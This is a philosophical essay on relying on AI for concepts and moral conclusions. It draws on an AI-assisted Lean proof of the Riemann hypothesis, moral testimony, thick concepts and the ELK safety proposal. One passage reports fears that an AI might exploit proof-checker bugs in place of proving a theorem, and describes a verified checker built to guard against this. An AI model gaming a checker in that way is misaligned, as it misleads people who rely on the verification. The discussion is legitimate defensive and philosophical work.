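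Counting the AI as a member would give the group someone who could explain K as far as anyone can, but it would also change who owns the conclusion. Suppose a council builds a bridge that a firm of engineers designed. The decision to build it belongs to the council, and the council and the firm together may understand the design, but that doesn't mean the council understands it. Likewise, if a hundred citizens and an AI jointly understood a conclusion, it would not follow that the citizens understood it.

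Worsnip describes Han van Wietmarschen's argument that deference can also conflict with what citizens owe each other. On this ideal of reciprocity, they should base political decisions on considerations they can justify to all the others. Suppose sixty members vote against Plan A because it is low in K, and forty vote for it because it would bring work to a poor valley. The forty can explain their reason to anyone. The sixty can let everyone inspect the AI's record and the results of their tests, but if someone from the valley asks what is wrong with the plan, the sixty have no answer that either side can assess.

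## What does the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis show about unread reasoning?

The sixty members who vote against Plan A cannot explain what is wrong with it. Mathematicians were recently in a similar position, but with much better grounds for their conclusion. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic as a mathematician, had proved the Riemann hypothesis together with the company's AI model, Claude, and he made their proof public on 20 November 2026. The proof was about 17 million lines of computer code, with no paper that anyone could read. By the next day experts had confirmed that it was correct, but hardly anyone could have explained why the hypothesis was true.

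### What the hypothesis says

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no factors except 1 and themselves. Primes seem to turn up irregularly, but mathematicians can estimate how many lie below a given number. A standard formula gives about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true figure is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, describes this as the best possible limit on the error.

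Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, introduces this as a sum that anyone could begin by hand:

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

When s is 2, the total approaches about 1.645. When s is 1, it grows without limit, so the function has no value there. Euler discovered that the function also equals a product with one factor for each prime, which is why it carries information about primes. Mathematicians can extend the function to every other number, including complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and correspond to points on a plane. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, every other point where it equals zero has a real part of ½, so all these points lie on one vertical line.

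### What the computers checked

Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean has to include every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows logically from earlier steps. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, points out that people could in theory check the steps by hand, but there are too many. Authors can build on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that human experts have vetted. According to a Chinese news report by Jay (2026), *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, Alpöge's proof was about seven times as long as Mathlib, and only one of the proof's 175,187 files contained any comments.

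It takes some care to interpret the news that a proof has passed Lean's checks. Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any such proof, especially one by an AI, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises them:

1. Does the statement in the code match the theorem as mathematicians understand it?
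2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Computers can do most of the work on the other three, but a person has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Buzzard gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's last theorem but allows the numbers to be zero. It is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of it, but it gives no error for the statement itself.

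The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof and addressed Buzzard's questions. The statement was Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof was the one in Mathlib, and several checkers written by different programmers in different programming languages accepted the proof.

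In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and some people feared that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has never seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. He nevertheless built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that con-leche checked about 1.5 million definitions and theorems in just over three minutes.

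Sutherland ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, a version of the same AI that had helped to find the proof. The checkers are ordinary programs that give the same result whoever runs them, so he didn't have to ask Claude whether the proof was right, which would have been a serious problem. Anyone who distrusts the checkers can write another. The assembly has no such program to check the AI's classifications.

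### The twenty lines a person has to read

Because the kernel takes care of the proof, people need to read only the statement to know what Alpöge and Claude proved. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* prints everything that a person has to read, which is nineteen lines of statements and a short list of axioms. Most of these lines concern a generalisation of the hypothesis to a family of similar functions. The definition of the original hypothesis takes two lines. In English, it is that for every complex number s, if

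- ζ(s) = 0,
- s is not a negative even number, and
- s is different from 1,

then s has a real part of ½.

In ordinary mathematics, the condition that s is not 1 would be unnecessary, because the zeta function has no value at 1 and so can't equal zero there. In Lean, however, every function must have a value everywhere. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll defined the zeta function for Mathlib with a formula that involves dividing by 1 − s. At s = 1 this is division by zero, which by convention gives zero in Lean, so their function has a meaningless value there of about −0.977.

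Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis did not exclude 1. Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed the problem. If the function's meaningless value at 1 had been zero, the statement in Lean would have been false, because the real part of 1 is not ½. That failure would have had nothing to do with prime numbers. The value is not zero, so excluding 1 makes no difference, and the two versions can be proved equivalent in Lean.

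Buzzard and Ellenberg could see the problem because they had studied the zeta function for years. They could compare it with the function in the code, and they knew that something odd happened at 1. A checker has nothing to compare a definition with, so it can prove facts about the function in the code, but not that this is the function Riemann had in mind.

People would eventually have noticed an error that made the statement false, because nobody could have proved it. An error that made the statement claim too little would be more dangerous. If someone had added the condition that the real part of s is greater than 1, the statement would be true and easy to prove, because the zeta function is never zero there, and every checker would accept the proof. Only a reader who understood the mathematics would notice that the statement was no longer the Riemann hypothesis.

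Twenty lines is a slight understatement, because "riemannZeta" in the statement is defined elsewhere in Mathlib, using further definitions. A reader who stops after twenty lines is trusting the people who wrote and vetted those definitions. Some theorems require far more reading. Buzzard discusses an AI proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thought the best evidence that the definitions were right was that the AI had managed to prove the theorem with them.

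### Is it a proof if nobody can follow it?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that mathematicians have not yet received what they wanted. They first made this argument in September, about an earlier AI result on fluid flow. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a machine could check without understanding it. An intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on to each other and use to make further progress. The two used to come together, because nobody could write down an enormous logical proof without grasping some of the ideas behind it. AI has made it possible to have a logical proof without an intelligible one.

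De Toffoli and Duede accept that a check in Lean makes a result certain, but they object to calling the result a solution. They compare it to "42", the answer that a computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* gives to the question of life, the universe and everything.

*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* argues that proofs must be intelligible and shareable to properly justify mathematical beliefs. It says proofs are special because they give people reasons that don't depend on anyone's word. In principle, a mathematician can check a proof alone.

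The Riemann proof may pass this test. A mathematician who doubts the announcement can download the code and run a checker on it. They would be relying on the checker and the people who designed it, but not on Claude's testimony. They would still have no idea why the theorem is true, so De Toffoli and Duede's argument is stronger about understanding than about trust.

An intelligible proof can also be worse evidence than an unintelligible one. Torres reports that on the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the same generalised hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had already spent months on it. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that readers using AI models had found problems. Anyone who wanted to know that day whether the hypothesis was true would have done better to rely on the proof that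 nobody could read. De Toffoli and Duede think that an inspiring argument with gaps is at least as serious a problem as an unintelligible proof.

On the other view, a checked result is knowledge whether or not anyone understands the proof. Hales says he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation, and a formal proof supplies both. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". These results now hold unconditionally, and mathematicians can use them without knowing how the proof works.

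The two sides disagree more about the word "proof" than about the facts. Mathematicians now know the hypothesis is true, but most don't understand why. They would fail Hills's tests for understanding. For example, they could not say whether the same argument would work for a slightly different function, and running the checker again would not help.

This puts them in much the same position as Oskar, who relies on the AI's record and can't explain what is wrong with Plan A. But they have better grounds than he does. Oskar knows that the AI has usually been right about plans, and it might still be wrong about this one. The checkers examined every step of this proof, so it doesn't matter how often Claude has been wrong before.

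Alpöge chose the setting for the argument and spent months guiding Claude towards a proof, but Claude suggested some of the crucial steps, and Alpöge released the code before he had mastered all the mathematics in it. If ownership requires understanding, he owned only part of the conclusion on 20 November, although he was fully answerable for it from the start.

### What people have understood since

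Mathematicians began to study the proof at once. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, written on the day of the release, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how far people had "digested" them. He put the Riemann proof last, behind one result with a readable paper and another whose readable paper needed more work. A very early look suggested that the proof used the full power of modern work in several advanced areas of number theory and geometry.

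Within days, a group of readers had mapped the argument's structure. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into fourteen components, but the outline is fairly simple:

1. Throughout arbitrarily late stretches of the number line, a certain sum over prime numbers stays below a bound that grows only slightly faster than the square root of the numbers involved.
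2. If the zeta function were zero at any point to the right of the line, the sum would break this bound.
3. So it is never zero to the right of the line.
4. The function has a symmetry that pairs each such point on the left with one on the right, so it is never zero on the left either, apart from the negative even numbers.

Mathematicians understand everything here except how to prove the bound. The proof gets the bound by using long chains of theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. The length of the chain grows roughly as the square root of the size of the numbers involved, so numbers around a million would need about a thousand lifts.

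The code was also much longer than necessary. Jay reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of it, and the rest builds tools, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Volunteers found that deleting unused code would shorten it by at most 8 per cent. On 25 November, however, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version rewritten with Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives its length as about 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in an edition for human readers. Checkers accepted the compact edition too, and it proves the same five theorems. It compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary machine, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful one. Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, compared with more than 250,000 pages in Alpöge's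 written version.

Even 1,300 pages of mathematics are hard to follow. Rubinstein used several AI models to help write a 265-page guide to the proof, which reduces the bound to thirteen simpler claims but does not prove any of them outright. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation of the hypothesis, but it also left the hardest estimate unproved. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk by the number theorist Jack Thorne, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Few of them can still have doubted that the hypothesis was true, so De Toffoli and Duede seem to be right that mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty.

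Such a guide may also describe a different argument from the one the computer checked. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean code for OpenAI's proof about fluids did not correspond to the written proof. Gemma similarly misdescribed one of its new words. In mathematics, people can at least translate the written account into Lean and check it separately.

### Why K is a harder case

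The Riemann proof is a good example of reasoning that people accepted before reading it, but a weaker example of a concept that only an AI can explain. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. Zador, who is not a mathematician, used AI to sort the steps of five proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps joined two different fields. These figures are rough because the sorting relied on the names of files and results, but they suggest that the proof is difficult mostly because of its length and breadth. Few people know all 12 fields, but each field has people who know it, so a group of mathematicians could probably explain the whole proof.

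Lean also excludes concepts like K. Anyone who introduces a new term in Lean has to define it using earlier terms, and such a definition is always a conservative extension. Claude therefore could not have used a term it could apply but not define, or brought in a conclusion unnoticed through a word like "Boche". The only other way to add a hidden assumption would have been through an extra axiom, and Rubinstein confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard ones. Lean does allow definitions far too long for anyone to grasp, but people can safely rely on a result without grasping such a concept if it appears only in the derivation and not in the conclusion.

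Suppose the AI tried to give the assembly the same kind of assurance. It might define K in Lean as a formula with 10,000 conditions, describe Plan A as a list of numbers, and prove that the plan scores low. Once the checkers confirmed the proof, the members could be certain that those numbers give a low score on that formula. But somebody would still have to ask, as Buzzard did, whether the statement in the code matches the one people care about. Number theorists could answer that for the zeta function because they knew the function before anyone wrote it in Lean. The members know K only from the AI and from simple cases, so they have almost nothing to compare the formula with. If the AI had left out a condition that matters only for complicated plans, no member would notice the omission the way Buzzard and Ellenberg noticed the trouble at 1.

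The conclusion that the assembly should reject Plan A is stated in familiar terms, but no checker could establish it. It depends on the premise that the assembly should reject any plan low in K, and that premise doesn't follow from any agreed axioms.

People can check some conclusions without a proof. Someone who can't follow a weather forecaster's methods can compare each forecast with the next day's weather, and after a few hundred forecasts will know how far to trust the forecaster. This works because the results come quickly and anyone can recognise rain. The results of a fifty-year plan come slowly, and the assembly will never find out how the plan it rejected would have gone.

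Lean can still help with the parts of the AI's case that don't depend on K. The members could ask the AI to prove that the costs of Plan A add up as it claims, or that a reservoir of a given size would last through a drought of a given length. They would need to read only the statements and the figures used in them. They would then have fewer claims to take on trust, but they would still have to trust the claims about K.

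## Does borrowing a concept matter more when the question is about values?

The premise that the assembly should reject any plan low in K is a claim about values, and the members have only the AI's word for it. People rely on experts for facts every day, but many philosophers find something odd about relying on others for a moral belief, even when the believer understands every concept in it. The members rely on the AI for both the moral belief and one of its concepts, K.

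### Google Maps and Google Morals

Most people believe a friend who says that it is raining. But Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, thinks that when the same friend says some war is unjust, people would do better to think the matter through themselves, even if the friend is trustworthy. Moral deference is believing a moral claim because another person believes it, and philosophers disagree about why it seems odd.

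In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) says he is happy to let his phone guide him around New York. He imagines an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions, such as whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the suffering of the animal. Relying on this app seems wrong to him, even if moral questions have objective answers and the app gives the right ones.

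Howell accepts that some people should defer on moral questions. Young children have to, and a sociopath often should. He claims only that moral deference has a drawback that other deference generally lacks. Moral deference can seem odd even when a person defers to his own past self, so the oddity doesn't come from suspicion of other people. If a man with amnesia discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should believe it again. But if he has forgotten his values and discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong, it seems strange for him to readopt that view just because he once held it.

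How odd deference seems also depends on what the source provides. A member who opposes Plan A because the AI says it will dry up the wells is relying on the AI only for a fact, and Howell sees little wrong with this. He is somewhat more troubled by what he calls derivative deference, in which the source works out what a person's own values imply, as when a priest advises someone torn between telling the truth and honouring their parents. He is most troubled by foundational deference, in which the source supplies a value the person did not have before.

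The members of the assembly can't easily tell which of these they are doing. K might combine things they already care about, such as fairness and room to change course, in a way too complicated for them to follow. The AI would then be working out what their values imply. Or K might be something they have never cared about. They agree with the AI about simple plans, which is some evidence that K reflects their values. But a new value could easily match their old ones in simple cases and conflict in complicated ones.

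### What might be wrong with moral deference

According to Fileva, Sarah McGrath doubts that there are moral experts or that anyone can tell who they are. A weather forecaster's record is easy to check, but a person could check a moral adviser's record only by already knowing the right answers, and would then hardly need the adviser. Howell replies that someone could test an adviser on questions they can answer and then defer to the adviser on others. Another reply is that people trust physicists whose records only other physicists can assess. Neither reply helps much with K, because the members can test the AI only on simple plans and it has no human peers to assess its record.

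Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, suggest that moral deference is suspicious because it is usually deference to a peer, someone no better placed to answer the question. It would be strange to ask a colleague whether breaking promises is wrong, because the colleague knows no more about it than anyone else. But if an AI were better than people at moral questions, this explanation would give people no reason to be wary of deferring to it.

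According to other explanations, people can learn moral truths from someone else but still lack something. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, thinks they lack understanding, meaning the ability to explain why a claim is true and apply the explanation to similar cases. She connects understanding with acting for the right reasons. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. A third might give correct change only because somebody told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he is not responding to what makes it right. Hills concludes that he does the right thing but his action lacks moral worth.

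Robert Hopkins similarly holds that testimony can make moral knowledge available, but that people aren't entitled to base a moral view on it unless they grasp the reasons for themselves. Someone who has only the testimony is a little like a juror who happens to read about a confession that the judge has excluded. The juror might know that the defendant is guilty but isn't allowed to use that knowledge to convict.

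Hills also reports an objection from Julia Markovits. A patient who takes a medicine because a doctor recommends it seems to do the right thing for the right reason, although only the doctor knows why the medicine works. Hills answers that the patient lacks the doctor's medical expertise, and that someone who defers to an adviser about morals likewise lacks a moral ability the adviser has. This seems right, but people readily forgive a lack of medical expertise, and her answer does not explain why they should be stricter about a lack of moral ability.

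Howell thinks understanding can't be the whole explanation, and gives two examples. Urkel has no moral intuitions, so he asks Google whether causing unnecessary pain is bad and whether one should hang an innocent man to prevent a riot. From the answers, he can work out and justify what to do in any other case. Ursula is bad at explaining her actions and following other people's explanations, but she reliably does the right thing and has appropriate feelings about it. In Hills's sense, Urkel understands a good deal and Ursula very little, yet Howell finds something admirable in Ursula that Urkel lacks.

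His own explanation is about character. A generous person reliably gives, is glad to give and has a strong sense of when giving is appropriate. Someone who gives because an app recommended it may have none of these traits, so their belief is cut off from the rest of their character. Hills replies that people's feelings can catch up later, and that moral intuitions can be just as isolated, as when someone "just sees" that stem cell research is acceptable without connecting this to anything else they believe.

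The members would find it harder to develop feelings that match their judgments about K. Someone who learns from an app that giving to the needy is right can still recognise people in need, and may come to feel for them. The members can't recognise low K in a complicated plan, so they can respond only to the AI's report.

### The case for deferring

Sliwa (2012) argues in *In defense of moral testimony* that strange examples have misled philosophers. In one, a man sees a child drowning in a lake and phones a friend to ask whether he should save the child, since doing so would ruin his new suit. Sliwa thinks the case is disturbing because the man needs to ask, and that someone so ignorant may as well take good advice.

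Sliwa's own examples are more ordinary. An engaged couple wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for the wedding. A journalist about to visit a dangerous area wonders whether evading her family's questions would be lying. They each ask a friend whose judgement they trust, which seems sensible. The couple have money at stake, so they may be biased. Some people are also better than others at particular moral distinctions, perhaps because they have had more practice. Sliwa compares this to reading X-rays, where doctors must see many images before they can tell signs of disease from harmless blotches.

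Fileva thinks such examples refute only an extreme version of the opposing view. It is fine to let a friend work out a restaurant tip merely to save oneself the trouble, but not whether a war is justified. She concludes that people need a good reason to defer to others about morals, but not about most facts. This fits Sliwa's examples well, because the people in them have good reasons to ask for help.

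In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people have a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong, at least when other things are equal, so deferring to a moral expert is sometimes required and even admirable. This reason for deferring could apply very widely. Suppose the assembly has to decide whether a plan would wrong the people of a valley. A member gets such questions right 60 per cent of the time, and an adviser 90 per cent. A member who insists on deciding alone accepts a 40 per cent chance of error instead of 10 per cent. The valley's residents bear the extra risk, and the member could hardly justify it to them by appealing to moral independence.

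Enoch still thinks there is something fishy about moral deference, and he appeals to the emotions that normally accompany moral judgements to explain why. In his view, people should be moved by what makes an act wrong, such as a child's fear, and not only by the fact that it is wrong. Fileva objects that someone can judge a distant calamity to be terrible without feeling distressed, and that nobody thinks such a judgement is improper.

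The argument from risk seems to be the best reason for the assembly to listen to the AI. But it requires evidence that the AI is good at judging what the assembly should do, not only at classifying plans by K. A machine might identify the colour of every plan's cover perfectly, but that wouldn't give the members a reason to reject the green ones. They would need evidence that people who followed the AI's advice did well, by standards the members could apply themselves.

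### Borrowing the concept as well as the verdict

Most of this debate is about verdicts in familiar terms, such as whether eating meat is wrong. In Sliwa's example, Anna wants to be polite but can't always tell whether an email she has written is rude, so she asks a friend who is better at judging tone. Sliwa stresses that Anna has the concept of rudeness but applies it rather coarsely.

Hills describes an example from Karen Jones that is closer to the assembly's situation. Peter is committed to opposing sexism, but he recognises only flagrant cases. When the women he knows call someone sexist for subtler reasons, he often can't see what they mean, even after they explain. Jones thinks he should have believed them. Like the members, Peter can apply the concept to simple cases but can't extend it to harder ones by himself. But he knows roughly what is bad about sexism, so when he takes the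 women's word he knows what he is opposing. The members have been told that low K is bad, but they don't know what is bad about it.

One might reply that borrowing a concept is the harmless part. In *Expert Deference About The Epistemic and Its Metaepistemological Significance*, Palmira describes John, who lacks the logical concept of material implication and asks Ann, who has it, whether it is correct to draw a certain conclusion. Palmira sees nothing suspicious in this, because the two already agree on a general principle about when to draw conclusions and John only needs Ann's conceptual expertise to apply it. Similarly, the members and the AI might agree that the assembly should choose good plans, and the AI might merely have a concept that helps them do so.

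This works if K only describes plans. If K also evaluates them, it would change the standard as well as help people apply it. Suppose someone with no concept of cruelty agreed that people should avoid doing wrong. If a friend taught them to see certain jokes as cruel, they would start objecting to things they had never minded, although the general principle would not have changed.

### Concepts that describe and evaluate at once

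Cruelty is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* also lists kind, tactful and selfish as thick, and contrasts them with thin concepts such as right and bad. The philosopher Bernard Williams described thick ethical concepts as both world-guided and action-guiding. In *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, Moore (2003) illustrates this with infidelity. Accusing someone of infidelity criticises them, but the accusation is mistaken if they broke no agreement.

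K may not be a thick concept. The AI might simply be describing Plan A when it reports that the plan is low in K, and its advice to reject such plans might be a separate recommendation. A member could then accept the report and ask why it mattered, just as they might if told that a plan was 300 pages long. If K is a thick concept like cruelty, that question would sound odder, though it could still make sense. Simon Kirchin points out in *Thick Evaluation* that Williams said only that thick concepts often provide reasons for action, and that other considerations can outweigh those reasons.

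Philosophers disagree about whether people can separate the descriptive and evaluative sides of a thick concept. Non-cognitivists, who hold roughly that moral judgements express attitudes instead of stating facts, think they can, as Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*. On their view, someone could learn which acts are cruel without sharing or understanding any objection to them. John McDowell argued that this was untenable. Mocking a stammer, leaving a dog in a hot car and refusing to visit a dying parent can all be cruel, but they have no obvious physical feature in common, and a surgeon who cuts someone open usually isn't cruel. An outsider who didn't understand why people object to cruelty could memorise these cases but wouldn't know how to judge a new one.

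Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply that people learn words like "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then agree about new cases, so the cases must share some pattern that people pick up. The pattern might be too complicated for anyone to state. Even so, a neural network that cared about nothing could perhaps learn to detect cruelty from enough labelled examples. But the labels would come from people who understand what is wrong with cruelty, so the network would be relying on their understanding. Its success would not show that someone could work out the pattern without such help.

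Williams accepted part of McDowell's argument but held that an outsider can understand a concept without sharing the values behind it. A sympathetic anthropologist can learn what a community's concept is for and then predict how people will apply it to new cases. Moore compares the anthropologist to someone who has lost an outlook they once had. A person who grew up calling women "unladylike" may no longer be able to use the word sincerely, but still knows which behaviour would have been called that and why their grandparents minded.

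In other work, Moore calls this a disengaged grasp of the concept. A person with an engaged grasp can also predict how others will apply the concept, but uses it in their own thinking and in deciding how to live. Ruth, who can classify new plans and explain what is wrong with those low in K, has at least a disengaged grasp. Oskar, who can classify only simple plans, lacks even a disengaged grasp of K for complicated ones. Nell, who uses "K" without thinking of the AI, is engaged with the concept but doesn't have much grasp of it. She uses the word in her own thinking and minds when a plan is low in K, but she can't tell by herself which complicated plans are.

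### Which kind of grasp does the assembly need?

The members may not need either kind of grasp to reject Plan A on the AI's advice. If they have good evidence that the advice is sound, then by Enoch's argument, they have a reason to follow it. They would be treating K as a sign of a bad plan, as a sailor who knows no meteorology treats a falling barometer as a sign of a storm.

They need more if they are to judge for themselves whether low K is a good reason to reject a plan. They then have to weigh K against jobs, homes and money, which requires some idea of what people would lose by having less of it. A disengaged grasp would be enough for this, and might even help, because someone who already cared about K might find it hard to consider giving it up.

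If the assembly wants K to become one of the community's own values, at least some people will need an engaged grasp of it. Otherwise the community would be following advice about a value that none of its members held. Williams thought that people have a reason to act only if it connects with something they already care about. Bergqvist notes that, on one reading of Williams's view, thick concepts therefore provide reasons only for people who share the outlook behind them. If K is thick and nobody shares its outlook, the fact that Plan A is low in K would not by itself give the members any reason to reject it.

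The members might still have a reason. They care about their grandchildren, and careful thought might lead from that concern to a concern for K. Williams allowed that people can have reasons they haven't noticed, if sound deliberation from their existing motivations would lead them to those reasons. It is less clear what to say if only an AI could carry out the deliberation. One could say that the reason is the members' own because the deliberation starts from what they care about, or that it isn't because they could never follow the deliberation to the end.

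K also differs from the concepts anthropologists study because no community lives by it. An anthropologist can watch how people use a concept in marriages, quarrels and funerals, and see what they get out of it. The members can only ask the AI what a life guided by K would be like.

### Could "ought" itself have rivals?

The members can at least use their ordinary concept of what they should do to ask whether they should care about K. But there might be alternatives to that concept too. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2026) restates a problem from his book *Choosing Normative Concepts*. He imagines a community that uses a concept ought* in place of our ought. The two concepts apply to different actions but have the same normative role, which means roughly that people use them in the same way to settle what to do and to criticise those who do otherwise.

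Suppose people ought to give weight to future generations, but ought* to do whatever is best for those now alive. We tell the other community that it ought not to drain its lake. It agrees, and adds that it ought* to drain the lake, which is also true. Neither side has its facts wrong. We can say there are reasons to go by ought, but the others can say equally truly that there are reasons* to go by ought*. Eklund, borrowing Tristram McPherson's phrase, calls this an alarming symmetry.

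We might try to break the symmetry by saying our concept is privileged. If "privileged" means that we ought to use the concept, the others can reply that theirs is privileged*. If it means something descriptive, such as "simpler", we can still ask why simplicity should guide anyone's life. Either way, we seem unable to state the question we wanted to ask without using one side's concepts.

Another response is to deny that ought* is possible. Perhaps any concept that people use to settle what to do must apply to the same actions as ours, so the other community has false beliefs about what it ought to do. Eklund finds it mysterious how a concept's role could guarantee this. He adds that a community might guide action with a whole system of concepts, none of which corresponded to ought, and this would raise much the same problem. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*,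 argues that people who think reality itself favours some ways of acting can answer the challenge without this theory of reference. Eklund's own view may be that there are facts about what people ought to do and facts about what they ought* to do, and no further question to answer.

In his review of Eklund's book, *Choosing Normative Concepts*, McPherson praises it for identifying new possibilities but finds its arguments against other views less persuasive. He also complains that Eklund never describes normative role in much detail, although a lot depends on it. That detail matters in practice because two real communities would rarely use a pair of words in exactly the same way, so it might often be unclear whether they disagreed about one question or were answering two different ones.

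K does not raise Eklund's problem directly, because it isn't a replacement for "should". The members can still ask whether they should reject plans low in K, and whether a plan high in K is also fair. But they could face a milder version of the problem if the AI gradually gave them many new evaluative concepts. Suppose they value thrift, and K looks like a bad guide by that standard because the plans highest in K are expensive. After ten years of using K, they might consider thrift petty and be glad they had changed. Their approval would not show that the change was an improvement, since people who had kept valuing thrift would be equally glad they had. They could judge each change better if they changed one concept at a time and used the others to evaluate it.

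### New cases and old concepts

An AI can also influence people's values without introducing any new words, because somebody has to decide how old concepts apply to new situations. Robert Miles argues in *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* that this decision depends on values. He is criticizing ELK ("eliciting latent knowledge"), an AI safety proposal meant partly to avoid having to teach an AI human values. The AI would learn human concepts from supposedly neutral questions, such as whether a diamond is on its pedestal. It would then truthfully answer questions about the likely results of a plan, and people would use their own values to decide whether to go ahead.

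Miles thinks this could fail for plans that lead to very strange situations. People revise their concepts when they face something new enough, and how they revise them depends on what they care about. An AI that had learned only their present concepts would not be able to extend them as people would.

The concept of death is a good example. For most of history, a person's heart, breathing and brain stopped at about the same time, so nobody had to say which of them mattered. Ventilators then allowed doctors to keep the heart beating in a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working. A perfect record of how people used the word "dead" in 1900 would not have settled whether this patient was dead. People had to consider why it matters whether someone is dead, for example when deciding whether to stop treatment, remove organs or hold a funeral, and some still disagree.

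Extending a concept to new cases doesn't always depend on what people value. AAPAE's *Julius Kovesi on concepts and moral philosophy* describes Kovesi's view that concepts are generally open-ended, so even a correct list of instances isn't enough to convey what a concept means. It gives the example of the 118 known chemical elements, to which chemists may add. But whether something counts as a new element depends on the number of protons in its atoms, not on what anyone values. Miles's argument is more convincing for concepts that people use to run their lives together, such as consent, harm and fairness.

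If the argument is right, the assembly gives up more than it may realise when it makes a rule that no future plan may be low in K. Suppose engineers propose thirty years later to move the whole town onto barges. What the AI said about reservoirs and roads may not determine whether this plan is low in K. When the AI answers, it may be deciding what the rule will protect from then on, as a legislature does when it amends a law. Judges do something similar when they decide whether a new punishment is cruel, but citizens know what cruelty is and can say that the judges are wrong.

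An AI that had also learned people's values might extend K as they would have wanted. That would be much safer, but the AI would then be making value judgements, which ELK was meant to leave to people. People's values may also allow more than one extension. Before there were ventilators, a wise observer who knew everything people cared about might have predicted that they would disagree about what counts as death, but could not have given them an answer they would all accept.

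### Rules for people who cannot follow the reasons

Members who rely on the AI for their own moral beliefs are also deciding for everybody who lives under the plan. Fileva thinks moral deference seems odd because people share a commitment to what she calls collective moral governance. Many societies expect every competent adult to help find the moral truth, by contributing arguments and by saying when a conclusion seems wrong to them, whereas people don't expect to get nearer to the truth in physics by consulting everyone. Someone who habitually defers on moral questions is therefore failing to do their share.

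Fileva illustrates this with two soldiers in Shakespeare's *Henry V*. The disguised king tells them his cause is just. One replies that this is more than they know. The other says they don't need to find out, because if the cause is wrong, their obedience will clear them of blame. A member who voted against Plan A and left the question of K entirely to the AI would be making a similar excuse. Fileva grants that not all societies have this commitment, since some expect people to follow elders or a holy book. She prefers a society that consults everyone, partly because even a very wise authority may overlook something, and partly because there is little dignity in a life spent following another person's moral judgement.

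Many political philosophers add a requirement of public justification. John Rawls held that when citizens decide basic political questions, they should be able to defend their decisions with reasons that others could reasonably accept. For example, someone defending a law against working on Sundays must offer more than the claim that God forbids it, because citizens of other religions have no reason to accept that claim.

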